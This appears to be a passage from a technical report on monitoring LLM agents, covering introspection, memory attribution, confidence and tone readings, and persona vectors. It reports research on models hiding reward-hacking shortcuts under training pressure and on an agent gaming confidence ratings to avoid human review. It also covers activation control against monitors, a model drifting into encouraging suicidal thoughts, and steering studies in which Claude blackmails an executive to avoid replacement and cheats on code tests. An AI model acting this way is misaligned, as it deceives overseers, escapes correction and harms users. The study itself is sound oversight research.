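*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that such conclusions go beyond the evidence and sets two conditions for introspection. The first is privileged access, meaning that the report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) had proposed a similar standard, under which introspection must be more reliable than any method available to an outsider that takes no more computation. In that paper's tests, models judged their own temperature setting no better than another model's.

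The other condition is second-order computation, which means the model must have a representation about one of its own representations, such as "my answer was a guess". Using an internal state isn't enough, because a model uses its activations even to classify a film review as negative, and nobody would call that introspection. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could be very accurate without any second-order computation, so accuracy alone can't show that a model meets this condition.

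Singh and colleagues then re-examined the neurofeedback task of Ji-An and colleagues. They shuffled the moral labels before finding the direction that separates them. The new direction was just as real a feature of the activations, but it no longer corresponded to anything in the sentences. The model's accuracy fell to about what it would get by always choosing the more common label. For the directions without an obvious meaning, simple classifiers given only the input words, before any processing by the model, did at least as well as the model. The models were probably learning which sentences got which label, as an outside reader could.

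The same problem affects *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026). In that study, a model read a false claim, for instance that the capital of France is Rome, and had to report how strongly its activations favored one of the two competing answers. Gemma 3 27B chose the right one of three levels 48% of the time for the true answer. A classifier that saw only the words for "France" and "Rome" managed 57%. (The classifier learned from several hundred examples and the model from 30, so this isn't a fair contest, but it does show that the names alone contain the information.)

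Lindsey's experiment gives the model privileged access to its internal state by design, so Singh and colleagues looked for a simpler explanation of the results. They added a "gaslight" condition, which left the model's activations unchanged but used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with a concept. When Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B could answer only "injection" or "nothing", they reproduced Lindsey's pattern but also labeled many of the gaslight trials as injections. When they could also answer that the text had been manipulated, neither model could tell the two kinds of manipulation apart. The models may therefore have been detecting that something was unusual, not that someone had changed their activations.

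### Replies and further tests

The gaslight test is limited evidence against genuine monitoring. Singh and colleagues concede that a genuine monitor could represent its own state without knowing what had caused it, much as a person can notice an odd mood without knowing why. They also couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used. Lindsey has some evidence that models can distinguish thoughts from text, since when asked, they could copy a sentence correctly and also name the unrelated concept injected while they read it.

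Singh and colleagues ask for evidence about the mechanism, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) provides some. When asked "Do you detect an injected thought?", Gemma 3 27B answers "No" by default because some of its components promote that answer. Other components, located soon after the point of injection, respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress the components that promote "No". Naming the injected concept relies on largely separate mechanisms in later layers.

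The circuit shows that detection isn't a trivial bias toward saying "yes", but it doesn't show whether detection is second-order. The mechanism responds to many kinds of disturbance by switching off a default "No". This is more elaborate than the imagined rule that checks the size of the activations, but it might serve much the same function.

The study also shows that training strongly affects what a model reports about itself. Before the training that turns it into an assistant, Gemma 3 27B reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. OLMo 3.1 32B could tell the difference only after training on pairs of better and worse replies. Removing the activation pattern linked to refusals from the finished Gemma model raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. A model's denial that it notices anything may therefore partly reflect a tendency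 to deny inner states.

Later work has mostly weakened the early claims that models can control their own activations. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) kept the visible text constant and didn't tell the models how the scores worked. Its results suggest that superficial mechanisms could explain the earlier successes. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) found that when models write freely, copying patterns from the examples explains at least part of the effect. With a fixed sentence, three of ten models still showed a small but significant effect. In-context control is probably too weak at present to defeat a monitor that reads activations, although larger models may differ.

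Ackerman's games remain the best evidence that models act on something like an internal confidence signal. Ackerman removed the effect of a list of visible cues, but a classifier trained on the full wording of the questions, as in the method of Singh and colleagues, might find others.

### Which uses of a monitor need introspection

The dispute doesn't matter for most of what the furniture shop wants. A rule for rechecking doubtful refusals works if errors are more common when ratings are low, and the shop can test that on past cases without knowing how the model produces the ratings. If the ratings depend only on the wording, a second model that reads the same text should do about as well, and the shop can use whichever is cheaper.

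| Use of the report | What the report must be |
|---|---|
| Choosing which replies to recheck | Predictive |
| Weighing the cost of a wrong refusal | Predictive and well calibrated |
| Telling a customer how firm an answer is | Faithful, and preferably predictive |
| Explaining why the agent refused | Introspective, or backed by other evidence |
| Revealing that the agent took a shortcut | Introspective and candid |

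Explanations need more evidence because there may be no past cases to check them against. Ji-An and colleagues cite research on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model combined several mechanisms, one of which estimated that the sum was near 92. When asked how it got the answer, it described steps it hadn't used. The answer was right and the explanation was plausible, so a reader couldn't have detected the mistake from the text alone. The shop agent's explanation that it refused the sofa because of the 30-day rule could be wrong in the same way.

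### Training models to express uncertainty faithfully

A model can be trained to report its internal uncertainty more closely even if nobody knows whether it introspects. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, had models attach a confidence score $c_i$ to each sentence of a reply. They estimated the internal confidence $g_i$ from how consistently the model made the same statement in other replies to the same question. The faithfulness of a reply with $N$ sentences is the share of scores that come within a tolerance $\tau$ of the estimate:

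$$F = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left(|c_i - g_i| < \tau\right)$$

The new element is that the model also has to predict $F$, and the training compares its prediction $\hat{F}$ with the result:

$$Z = 1 - (\hat{F} - F)^2$$

Suppose three of a reply's four scores are faithful, so $F = 0.75$. If the model predicted 0.95, $Z$ is 0.96; if it predicted 0.25, $Z$ is 0.75. For replies that are more faithful than average for their question, the training multiplies the faithfulness part of the learning signal by $1 + Z$, which is 1.96 or 1.75 in this example. Good self-assessment therefore strengthens the signal from a faithful reply but can't make up for a lack of faithfulness. The reward also includes correctness and ordinary calibration, so that the model doesn't sacrifice them.

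This improved results by up to 63% over the same training without the self-assessment. The models trained on a single dataset, but the gain carried over to other tasks, and accuracy held up. In a separate step, another model turns the scores into phrases such as "probably" or "I'm not certain". On average, human judges preferred this phrasing to that of the strongest competing method 96% of the time.

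A faithful report still can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. The training also doesn't require the model to read its own state, since the model could instead learn which kinds of questions tend to produce varying answers.

### When a report carries a penalty

Training can also make a report less honest. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates the effect of training that acts directly on a model's written reasoning. The passage, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), concerns reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task properly.

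During one small training run, open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, measured by how often the model's reasoning used terms related to hacking. Features of the solutions that tend to go with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned.

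In a comparable run, Google removed the reasoning from view, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Direct pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the lack of mentions in the first run. That run was not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger models. But the risk is general, because a model whose reward drops when it mentions a shortcut can avoid the drop by not mentioning it.

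Confidence ratings can suffer the same fate. Suppose the shop trains its agent with the reward from the last section, which favors honest ratings, and then subtracts 0.2 whenever a rating below 70% sends a reply to a human, because staff time is expensive. An agent with a real chance of 60% earns on average

$$0.6^2 - 0.2 = 0.16$$

if it says 60%, and

$$0.6^2 - (0.7 - 0.6)^2 = 0.35$$

if it says 70%. Overstating pays whenever $(0.7 - p)^2$ is less than 0.2, which covers every real chance $p$ from about 25% up to 70%. The agent would learn to rate nearly all its doubtful replies at exactly 70%, and the humans would stop seeing them. The shop can avoid this by keeping the cost of staff time out of the agent's reward and using it only to decide which ratings should send a reply to a human.

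## Recording which memories shaped an answer

The sample record for the sofa refusal takes its list of two retrieved notes from the search log, but relies on a model's guess about which note shaped the draft. A log entry such as "memory used" doesn't show this difference, because it may mean that a search retrieved the note, the harness placed it in the context, the model cited it, or the answer would have been different without it.

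Suppose the furniture shop's search now finds four notes, but the harness has room for only three. The agent refuses the return and cites the general policy.

| Note | Retrieved | In the context | Cited | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General returns, 30 days | Yes | Yes | Yes | Almost none |
| Staff FAQ, repeats the 30 days | Yes | Yes | No | Almost none |
| Holiday returns, 60 days, undated | Yes | Yes | No | Refusal becomes more likely |
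| Delivery fees | Yes | No | No | None |

Removing the cited note barely changes the answer because the FAQ contains the same rule. The holiday note affects the answer by making the agent less inclined to refuse, but a log of citations would omit it.

A memory can affect an answer without being a good reason for it, as when an agent acts on a false memory. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates what influenced an outcome from the evidence that supports it.

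### Retrieval logs and citations

The harness can log the first two kinds of use exactly. Many memory searches convert the query and each note into lists of numbers, $a$ and $b$, and rank the notes by cosine similarity:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

A score near 1 means the two texts are close in meaning. The log should separate the notes the search found from those the model could read, because the number of notes in each group can be very different. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) studied a search agent that retrieved 50 paragraphs for each query but saw at most ten of them.

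A high similarity score doesn't make a memory safe to reuse. *Understanding and Mitigating Inference-Time Overreliance Using Agentic Memory* (2026) gives an example in which the stored problem asks whether eating citrus increases the chance of scurvy, and the stored answer is "Yes". A new problem has the same variables and causal graph, but its numbers make the right answer "No", because the probability of scurvy is 0.38 with citrus and 0.41 without. A memory system called Mem0 passed the whole stored problem to the model, which repeated "Yes".

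Citations are harder to interpret. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) distinguishes a correct citation, whose source supports the statement, from a faithful one, whose source the model relied on. A model that knows from training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can write the answer first and then cite any document that agrees. That citation is correct but not faithful, because the document didn't affect the answer.

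Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a model's citations change. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, five passages per question and told it to end every sentence with one citation. They then copied four words from a sentence in the model's answer to the end of a passage the model hadn't cited for that sentence, and ran the model again. In one case, the model had said that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the article was still in the context.

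On three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, the citation moved to the altered passage for 145 of 1,123 sentences (13%), and on questions about web pages it moved for 3%. Without the added words, the rate is zero because the model receives its original context and repeats its original answer.

The true rate of unfaithful citations may differ from 13%. A citation that doesn't change may still point to a passage the model didn't rely on, which would make the rate higher. Khan and Bhuyan also concede that the altered passage contains some of the claim's words, so a model that cites it may only be following the instruction to answer from the passages, which would make the rate lower.

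They ran the same test on three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model, using rewards for correct final answers. Two of them moved their citations about as often as the original model. The third, R-Search, did so slightly more often, by 3 percentage points on the web questions. The training gave the agents no reason to cite better, since a wrong citation cost them nothing. (Khan and Bhuyan supplied the passages themselves, so the agents might cite differently when they run their own searches.)

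Some memory systems enforce citations. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) describes "citation-locked" answers, in which each claim must have a cited item that supports it. This rule would stop the shop's agent from citing the delivery note for a refusal. It can't detect an agent that decides to refuse and then looks for a note that supports the refusal.

### Removal tests

To find out whether a note influenced an answer, engineers can run the model again without it. If $C$ is the context and $m$ the note, the effect is

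$$\Delta(m) = P(\text{refuse} \mid C) - P(\text{refuse} \mid C \text{ without } m)$$

In the earlier, simpler case, the context holds only the general policy and the holiday note. If the agent refuses with a probability of 0.80 when both are present and 0.25 when the general policy is removed, the policy's effect is 0.55. With a commercial model whose token probabilities aren't available, the shop would have to sample replies and count the refusals. Twenty replies with the policy and twenty without would give a standard error of about 0.13, which is small enough to detect an effect of this size.

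Now add the staff FAQ, which repeats the 30-day rule. The holiday note stays in the context throughout.

| Other notes in the context | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|
| None | 0.25 |
| General policy | 0.80 |
| Staff FAQ | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.81 |

Removing the general policy lowers the probability by only 0.02, and removing the FAQ lowers it by 0.01, but removing both lowers it by 0.56. A monitor that tests one note at a time would rate both as unimportant.

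One remedy is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages a note's effect over every order in which the notes could have been added. Here there are two orders, so the general policy gets

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.80 - 0.25) + (0.81 - 0.79)\big] = 0.285$$

and the FAQ gets 0.275. The two values add up to 0.56. But the calculation needs the probability for every combination of notes, and ten notes have 1,024 combinations. It would be cheaper to group notes with the same content and remove each group as a whole.

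A note can also be redundant because of what the model learned in training. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues give this as one reason agents often ignore their memories. On factual questions, emptying or scrambling the stored experience hardly changed the results.

When an agent works through many steps, a memory can also matter because the agent needs it for the next step. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues describe an agent that had to find the party of Hawaii's sixth governor. An early passage didn't give the party, but it gave the governor's name, Linda Lingle, which the agent needed for its next search. A later passage about Lingle's party would have looked more useful, but the agent had already read that she was a Republican.

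Mukhopadhyay and colleagues measured such effects by deleting each document an agent had read, one at a time, and replaying the rest of the run. They scored 23,322 deletions by the quality of the final answer, the quality of the next search and the number of turns. This score was almost unrelated to whether the document on its own helped a model answer the question (a correlation of −0.03). They conclude that about 36% of the documents looked useless in isolation but mattered to the run.

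That share is probably too high. The final answers were slightly better after a deletion, by 0.02 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, so the deletions that did harm were offset by others that helped. Almost any change to the context can change what an agent does next. The test would need a control, such as an equally large change to irrelevant text, to separate this effect from real reliance.

Zhao and colleagues studied agents that navigate websites with the help of short lessons written after earlier runs. Removing the lessons lowered the success rate, but replacing them with strings such as "%$#&" generally did little or no harm, so much of the benefit apparently came from having some text there, whatever it contained. To check whether an agent used a note's content, a test should therefore replace the note with an unrelated one as well as remove it. In the same study, agents relied much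 more on full records of earlier runs than on summaries of them, so a lesson that the shop distills from a hundred conversations may be in the context without affecting the answer.

Replies also vary by chance, so a better reply doesn't prove that a memory helped. In *ConMem* (2026), a judge compares replies written with and without the memory, without being told which is which, and a separate check determines whether the reply written with the memory used it. The memory gets credit only if that reply is judged better and used the memory.

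### Memories that the search never finds

A shop might want to delete notes that never help. It could do so by removing each note from the store and checking whether the answers get worse, but Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, show that this test fails for notes the search doesn't find. For a given question, the value of keeping a note $m$ in the store is

$$U(m) = P(m \text{ is retrieved}) \times U_R(m)$$

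where $U_R(m)$ is the improvement the note brings when it is in the context. If a note raises the chance of a right answer by 0.30 but the search finds it only 10% of the time, its value is 0.03. If the search never finds it, its value is 0, however much it would have helped. On two memory benchmarks, this problem affected 54% and 67% of the memories that the questions required.

Behnam and Wang's solution is to reserve a few places in the context for randomly chosen notes. With 90 questions, two reserved places and 32 notes, every note appears five or six times, so its effect can be estimated. On one of the benchmarks, this raised the AUROC for identifying required memories from 0.54 to 0.66. That is still not accurate enough to delete notes automatically, and a note's average value on past questions didn't predict its value on new ones. The random notes also take space from relevant ones,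 so the shop should run the test on old questions, not on those from customers waiting for a reply.

### Quality signals for the retrieved notes

Removal tests require extra runs, so they are better suited to occasional audits than to every reply. A monitor can compute cheaper signals from the retrieved notes themselves. Popoto's *Metacognitive Memory Layer*, part of a Python library for agent memory, does this without asking the model anything. It records four values for each set of notes:

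- the average confidence stored with the notes
- the spread of their search scores, as the standard deviation divided by the mean
- the share of notes whose score has decayed below a cutoff with age
- a "feeling of knowing", which estimates whether the store holds anything on the topic

The sofa notes had search scores of 0.91 and 0.87, so their spread is 0.02 / 0.89, or about 0.02. If the second score had been 0.30, the spread would have been 0.50, a sign that one note dominates. A low spread only means that the notes matched the query about equally well. They may still contradict each other, as these two do. None of the four values measures conflict, so the shop would need a separate check for that.

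Popoto's feeling of knowing is a weighted sum,

$$\text{FOK} = 0.4f + 0.4n + 0.2s$$

where $f$ is 1 if the search term is probably in the store and 0 if it isn't, $n$ is the number of candidate notes as a share of the maximum, and $s$ is the share of candidates whose scores fall below the cutoff. The last term has an odd effect. If a familiar term brings up the maximum number of candidates and all are strong matches, the result is 0.8. If all are weak matches, it is 1.0. That suits the psychological idea of a memory just out of reach, but it makes the value a poor guide to whether the notes are any good. The documentation suggests skipping the full search when the value is below 0.3, which is a more sensible use.

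Missing information can also look reassuring. Popoto sets the average confidence to 1 if the store doesn't track confidence, and the share of stale notes to 0 if it doesn't track aging. A record should leave such fields blank. Age is only a rough signal of whether a note is out of date, since a three-year-old policy may still apply and a day-old one may already have been replaced.

After the reply, the application can label each memory as "acted", "used", "dismissed", "deferred" or "contradicted". "Acted" means the memory appeared in the reply, and "used" means it informed the reasoning but didn't appear. The labels can change the confidence stored with a memory, so a wrong label can affect later searches. Popoto doesn't determine which label is right. If the application asks the model which notes informed its reasoning, the record still depends on self-report.

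### Confidence in oneself and trust in a source

When the agent refuses the sofa with a confidence of 55%, the number doesn't show whether the model doubts its own reading of the policy or the policy note itself. Unlu (2026), in *Know When to Trust the Skill*, proposes recording the two separately. The framework, MESA-S, has one value for the model's confidence in its own knowledge ($p_{\text{self}}$) and another for its confidence in an external source ($p_{\text{source}}$), which it multiplies by a prior level of trust in that source ($V$). The two options to compare are roughly

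$$\text{own answer} = \alpha\, p_{\text{self}}\, U_1, \qquad \text{source} = (1 - \alpha)\, V p_{\text{source}}\, U_2 - \lambda \cdot \text{cost}$$

where $U_1$ and $U_2$ are the benefits of each option, and $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are weights. Suppose both benefits are 1, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the weighted cost of using the source is 0.02. The model knows little about this shop, so $p_{\text{self}}$ is 0.30 and its own answer is worth 0.15. A dated policy with $V = 0.9$ and $p_{\text{source}} = 0.9$ is worth 0.385. The undated holiday note, with $V = 0.3$, is worth only 0.115. If it were the only note, the model's own answer would win, but the agent should really ask a member of staff.

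(The published formula adds the two parts together and picks the action with the highest total. Self-confidence then contributes the same amount to every action and can't affect the choice. In practice MESA-S doesn't compute the formula but uses a structured prompt.)

Unlu tested the MESA-S prompt with Gemini 3.1 Pro on 150 items, including questions that needed current information, trick questions, and tasks for which a relevant but malicious or outdated tool was available. The model handled all of them correctly with the prompt and a third of them without it. On the tool tasks, removing the trust check cut the score from 100% to 50%. Merging the two confidence values into one made no difference, so the test supports checking sources but gives no evidence that two confidence values work better than one.

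Distinguishing memories from knowledge learned in training still seems useful when the two conflict. Which one the agent should trust depends on the subject. The model can't have learned the shop's current return policy in training, so a dated note from a known source should override its guess. But if a note denied online customers in the EU any right to cancel, the model's general knowledge of the 14-day withdrawal period would be a good reason to hold the reply and check. For facts that change, such as prices, the agent should look for a current source unless the note is clearly recent.

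The monitor can detect such conflicts by asking the question again without any notes. If the two answers differ, the record should keep both, along with the date and origin of the note. Some notes are summaries that a model wrote from earlier conversations. Their origin can be hard to trace because their citations may cover only part of the history that supports them, as *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) points out.

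An agent may not resolve the conflict sensibly by itself. In an example from *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026), the agent's memories always paired "Tuesday" with doubling a total. A new problem mentioned Tuesday but required only the total, which was 61. The agent identified 61 as the right answer, then doubled it anyway and answered 122.

### What agents know about their own memory

In a judgment of learning, a person predicts how well they will remember something later. Huff and Ulakci (2024), in *Judgment of Learning*, adapted this task for GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. The models rated the memorability of 45 confusing sentences, such as "Because Bill drinks wine is never kept in the house". Seventy-eight people rated sentences from the same set and later tried to recognize the ones they had seen. People's ratings predicted their own recognition performance, but the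 models' ratings didn't reliably predict how well people did.

The models never took a memory test, so this was not a test of whether models can predict their own future memory, although Liu and colleagues describe it as one. The models predicted other people's memory, which was harder than the human participants' task of predicting their own. The result also doesn't show that the models were worse than people. When the sentences came with a fitting context, the slope relating ratings to recognition was 0.167 for people and 0.045 for GPT-4o, but GPT-4o's 95% confidence interval (−0.159 to 0.248) includes the human value.

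For an agent, it is more useful to know what its store contains. *Knowing the Store* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026) tested whether models can tell, before searching, that a store holds a record they should no longer rely on. The models saw only a list of topic names and the number of active, replaced, cancelled and expired records. Each of 148 questions came with three versions of the same store. For a question about a Carnival trip, for example, the trip was still planned in one version, cancelled in another and absent from the third.

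When the list of replaced topics was short, no model reliably beat a simple program that looked for the name most similar to the question. When Mullick and Tüzün padded the list to 60 names, the program's AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.74, while GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol lost only 0.06 to 0.07. The information in the summary also mattered. Claude Haiku 4.5's AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.71 when it used the summary that a real memory system wrote about its own records. For the furniture shop, marking the old return policy as replaced may therefore help more than switching to a stronger model.

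Agents can also be unaware that the harness has replaced part of their context with a summary, a step called compaction. In *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself* (2026), Waites describes asking an agent whether this had happened to it. The agent said no. It could describe the summary accurately, but said it was a briefing that the system provides at the start of a conversation. After Waites added a line to the context that gave the number of compactions, the agent answered correctly.

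This is a single demonstration, but the reason for the mistake is general. The model sees only the current context, which contains no trace of what was there before. The agent could read the answer from the added line, but it gained no new ability to observe itself. A counter also doesn't show what the summary left out. If the customer mentioned early on that she bought the sofa in a holiday sale and the summary dropped it, the agent can't know that the 60-day period might apply. The harness can keep the original conversation and record which messages each summary replaced, so that the agent can look them up before it refuses.

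## Recording tone

In the sample record for the sofa refusal, the tone entry was "Polite, firm". "Polite" describes the style of the text, and "firm" describes how certain the wording sounds. Researchers also use words such as "calm" or "sycophantic" (too ready to agree or flatter) for patterns in a model's activations, which may not show in the text. A monitor should record these three kinds of tone separately, because a reply can be curt and sound hesitant, or be warm and sound completely certain.

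It should also keep all of them apart from the question of whether the reply is right. Suppose the customer bought her sofa in the holiday sale and therefore has 60 days to return it. The agent drafts: "Thank you for getting in touch, and I'm sorry the sofa didn't work out. Our return period is 30 days, so we can't take it back." This is polite, assured and wrong. A monitor might record the following (the values are invented):

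| Reading | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Style | A second model rates the draft | Polite, 92 out of 100 |
| Certainty of the wording | A table of phrases and probabilities | 0.95 |
| Emotion-like state | A direction in the activations | Calm, slightly above average |
| Confidence in the answer | Self-report | 0.55 |

A correct refusal to another customer could produce the same first three values, so none of them indicates the mistake. Comparing two rows does give a warning, because the draft sounds 95% sure but the model gives it a 55% chance of being right.

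### Reading the style of a draft

The simplest method is to give a second model the draft and a description of the trait, and ask it to score the draft. This works less well for subtle traits. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini misclassified some replies when judging toxicity and sycophancy, and the researchers replaced it with the larger GPT-4.1.

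Ordinary code can also measure style. *ContextEcho* (2026), a test of whether a model's character changes during long coding sessions, counts features such as hedging, expressive language, line breaks and length. The counts agreed with a judge model's scores, which suggests that the text itself had changed and the judge hadn't just become stricter.

A third method uses the probabilities of a small language model. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, measured warmth with a metric called SocioT. It compares how likely a text is after an opening that suggests a close relationship and after one that suggests a distant one. In simplified form:

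$$W = \ln P(\text{text} \mid \text{“My friend said”}) - \ln P(\text{text} \mid \text{“The stranger said”})$$

If a reply is four times as likely after "My friend said", its score is ln 4, or about 1.39. The probabilities come from GPT-2, which was trained mostly on English text, so the score would mean little for a reply in German.

Style also depends on the customer and the agent's instructions. An agent told to be brief will sound cool, and many agents answer a one-line complaint more curtly than a long, friendly message. The shop should therefore compare a draft with earlier replies to similar messages, written under the same instructions and in the same language.

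### How certain the wording sounds

A monitor needs a table that maps phrases to numbers. Sherman Kent, an analyst at the CIA, proposed one in 1964 because readers of intelligence reports disagreed about what the phrases meant. In Kent's table, "probable" stands for about 75% and "almost certain" for about 93%. The shop could use similar values and assign 0.95 to statements without a hedge.

Searching for hedging phrases isn't enough, because many of them have other uses. "I'm afraid we can't take it back" expresses regret, not doubt, and "You might want to check your receipt" is a suggestion. A hedge may also cover only part of a sentence. In "The holiday policy probably applies, so you have 60 days", the doubt is about which policy applies, but a hurried customer will remember the 60 days. A second model can match each hedge to the claim it qualifies.

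With a value $w$ for the wording and a confidence $c$ for the same claim, the mismatch is

$$w - c = 0.95 - 0.55 = 0.40$$

A large positive value means that the reply sounds surer than the model's own rating justifies. The value is reliable only if the rating is. If the model were 97% confident in the wrong refusal, the mismatch would disappear. The shop can also leave out the model's confidence and check the wording against outcomes. If replies without hedges are right 80% of the time, their wording overstates their accuracy by 15 percentage points.

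Liu and colleagues describe a gap between what models know and what users believe the models know. Steyvers and colleagues measured this gap in experiments published in 2025. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with a model's usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

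Overly assured wording can also hide wrong answers from the shop. A customer who is wrongly refused may ask again or send her receipt if the refusal sounds hesitant, but give up if it sounds firm. If she gives up, the shop never learns that the answer was wrong, and its records make firm refusals look more accurate than they are.

### Persona vectors

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which represent a character trait as a direction in a model's activations. Unlike the probes described earlier, persona vectors don't require a trained classifier. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the procedure, and *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) gives the numbers.

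1. A strong model receives the name and description of a trait. It writes five pairs of instructions, one of each pair encouraging the trait and the other suppressing it. It also writes 40 questions and a scoring guide, and half of the questions are set aside for testing.
2. The model under study answers each remaining question ten times under each instruction. That makes 1,000 answers on each side.
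3. A judge model scores the answers and discards those that don't match their instruction, such as a friendly answer to an instruction to be rude.
4. The researchers average the activations over the tokens of each answer at one layer, then over all the answers on each side. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{opposite}}$$

5. To read a new state $h$, they project it onto the vector:

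$$s = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If warm answers average (5, 2) and curt ones average (2, −2), the vector from curt to warm is (3, 4), and its length is 5. A new state of (4, 1) scores (12 + 4) / 5 = 3.2. The average warm answer scores 4.6 and the average curt one −0.4, so the new state is closer to warm.

The third step affects how well the vectors work. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, the first vectors for toxicity and sycophancy did poorly in tests because the judge made mistakes and because Llama often refused to write the toxic answers, which left too few examples. Generating more answers and using the better judge solved both problems.

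More than one vector can represent the same trait. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for traits such as impoliteness and humor at 17 points in the training of OLMo-3 7B, an open model. The earliest usable vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, but adding these early vectors to the finished chat model's activations still brought out the traits. Different ways of eliciting a trait also captured different aspects of it. A record should therefore identify the vector that produced a reading, because two vectors called "impolite" may measure somewhat different things.

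### Predicting a reply's character before the model writes it

A monitor can take a reading of a trait at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts its reply. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this reading predicts how strongly the trait will appear in the reply, but the book gives no figure for accuracy.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, compared emotion readings from Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and during its replies. They used eight messages that called for a reply with a different emotion from the user's own, such as one from a user who had put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency. Readings taken just before the reply had a correlation of 0.87 with the average readings over its first 20 tokens, accounting for about three-quarters of the variation. Readings at the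 end of the user's message had a correlation of 0.59, accounting for about a third.

The test was small, with eight messages, and it used the same vectors for both sides of the comparison. The result shows that the state before the reply largely carries over into the state during the reply, but not how well the reading predicts what a person would think of the text. The shop could test this by having staff rate the tone of a few hundred replies and comparing their ratings with the readings.

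In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) showed such forecasts to people designing their own chatbots. Measured against the vector readings, the designers misjudged 11 of 15 traits. This shows that the designers and the vectors disagreed, but not which were closer to the chatbots' actual behavior.

The conversation also affects the readings. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked how far a model's activations were from those of its normal assistant character. In a conversation with a simulated user in emotional distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted from that character and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. A change in a reading can therefore reflect what the customer wrote as well as what the agent is about to do.

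### Emotion representations and what they cause

Sofroniew and colleagues built their emotion vectors from stories. For each of 171 emotions, Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics without naming the emotion. The researchers averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then removed the directions along which activations varied most in neutral dialogues, since those probably had little to do with emotion.

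The vectors respond to the meaning of a situation, not only to emotional words. In one test, a user wrote that they felt great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asked for more. The "terrified" reading was higher when the message gave the dose as 8,000 mg instead of 1,000 mg, although the user sounded equally cheerful. These readings differ from the emotional score in the Metacognitive State Vector, which a model reports in words about a query.

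An accurate reading doesn't prove that the state affects the output. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about emotion probes: high accuracy shows that the information is present, but not that changing it would change the text. To test for an effect, researchers use steering, which works like Lindsey's concept injection and adds a multiple of the vector to the activations:

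$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the emotion and a negative one weakens it. Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude in two situations that invite bad behavior. In one, Claude acts as an email assistant and learns that a company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In the other, Claude has to write code that adds up a list of numbers within a time limit too short for any general solution. The tests use evenly spaced numbers, so Claude can cheat with a formula that works only for those.

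| Steering (5% of typical activation size) | Blackmail | Cheating on the code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Toward "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Toward "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

The blackmail test used an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final one recognized the scenario as a test too often. Across seven impossible coding tasks, cheating rose from about 5% with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with equally strong steering toward it. Steering toward "happy" and steering toward "sad" both reduced blackmail, so the effects don't depend simply on whether an emotion is positive or negative.

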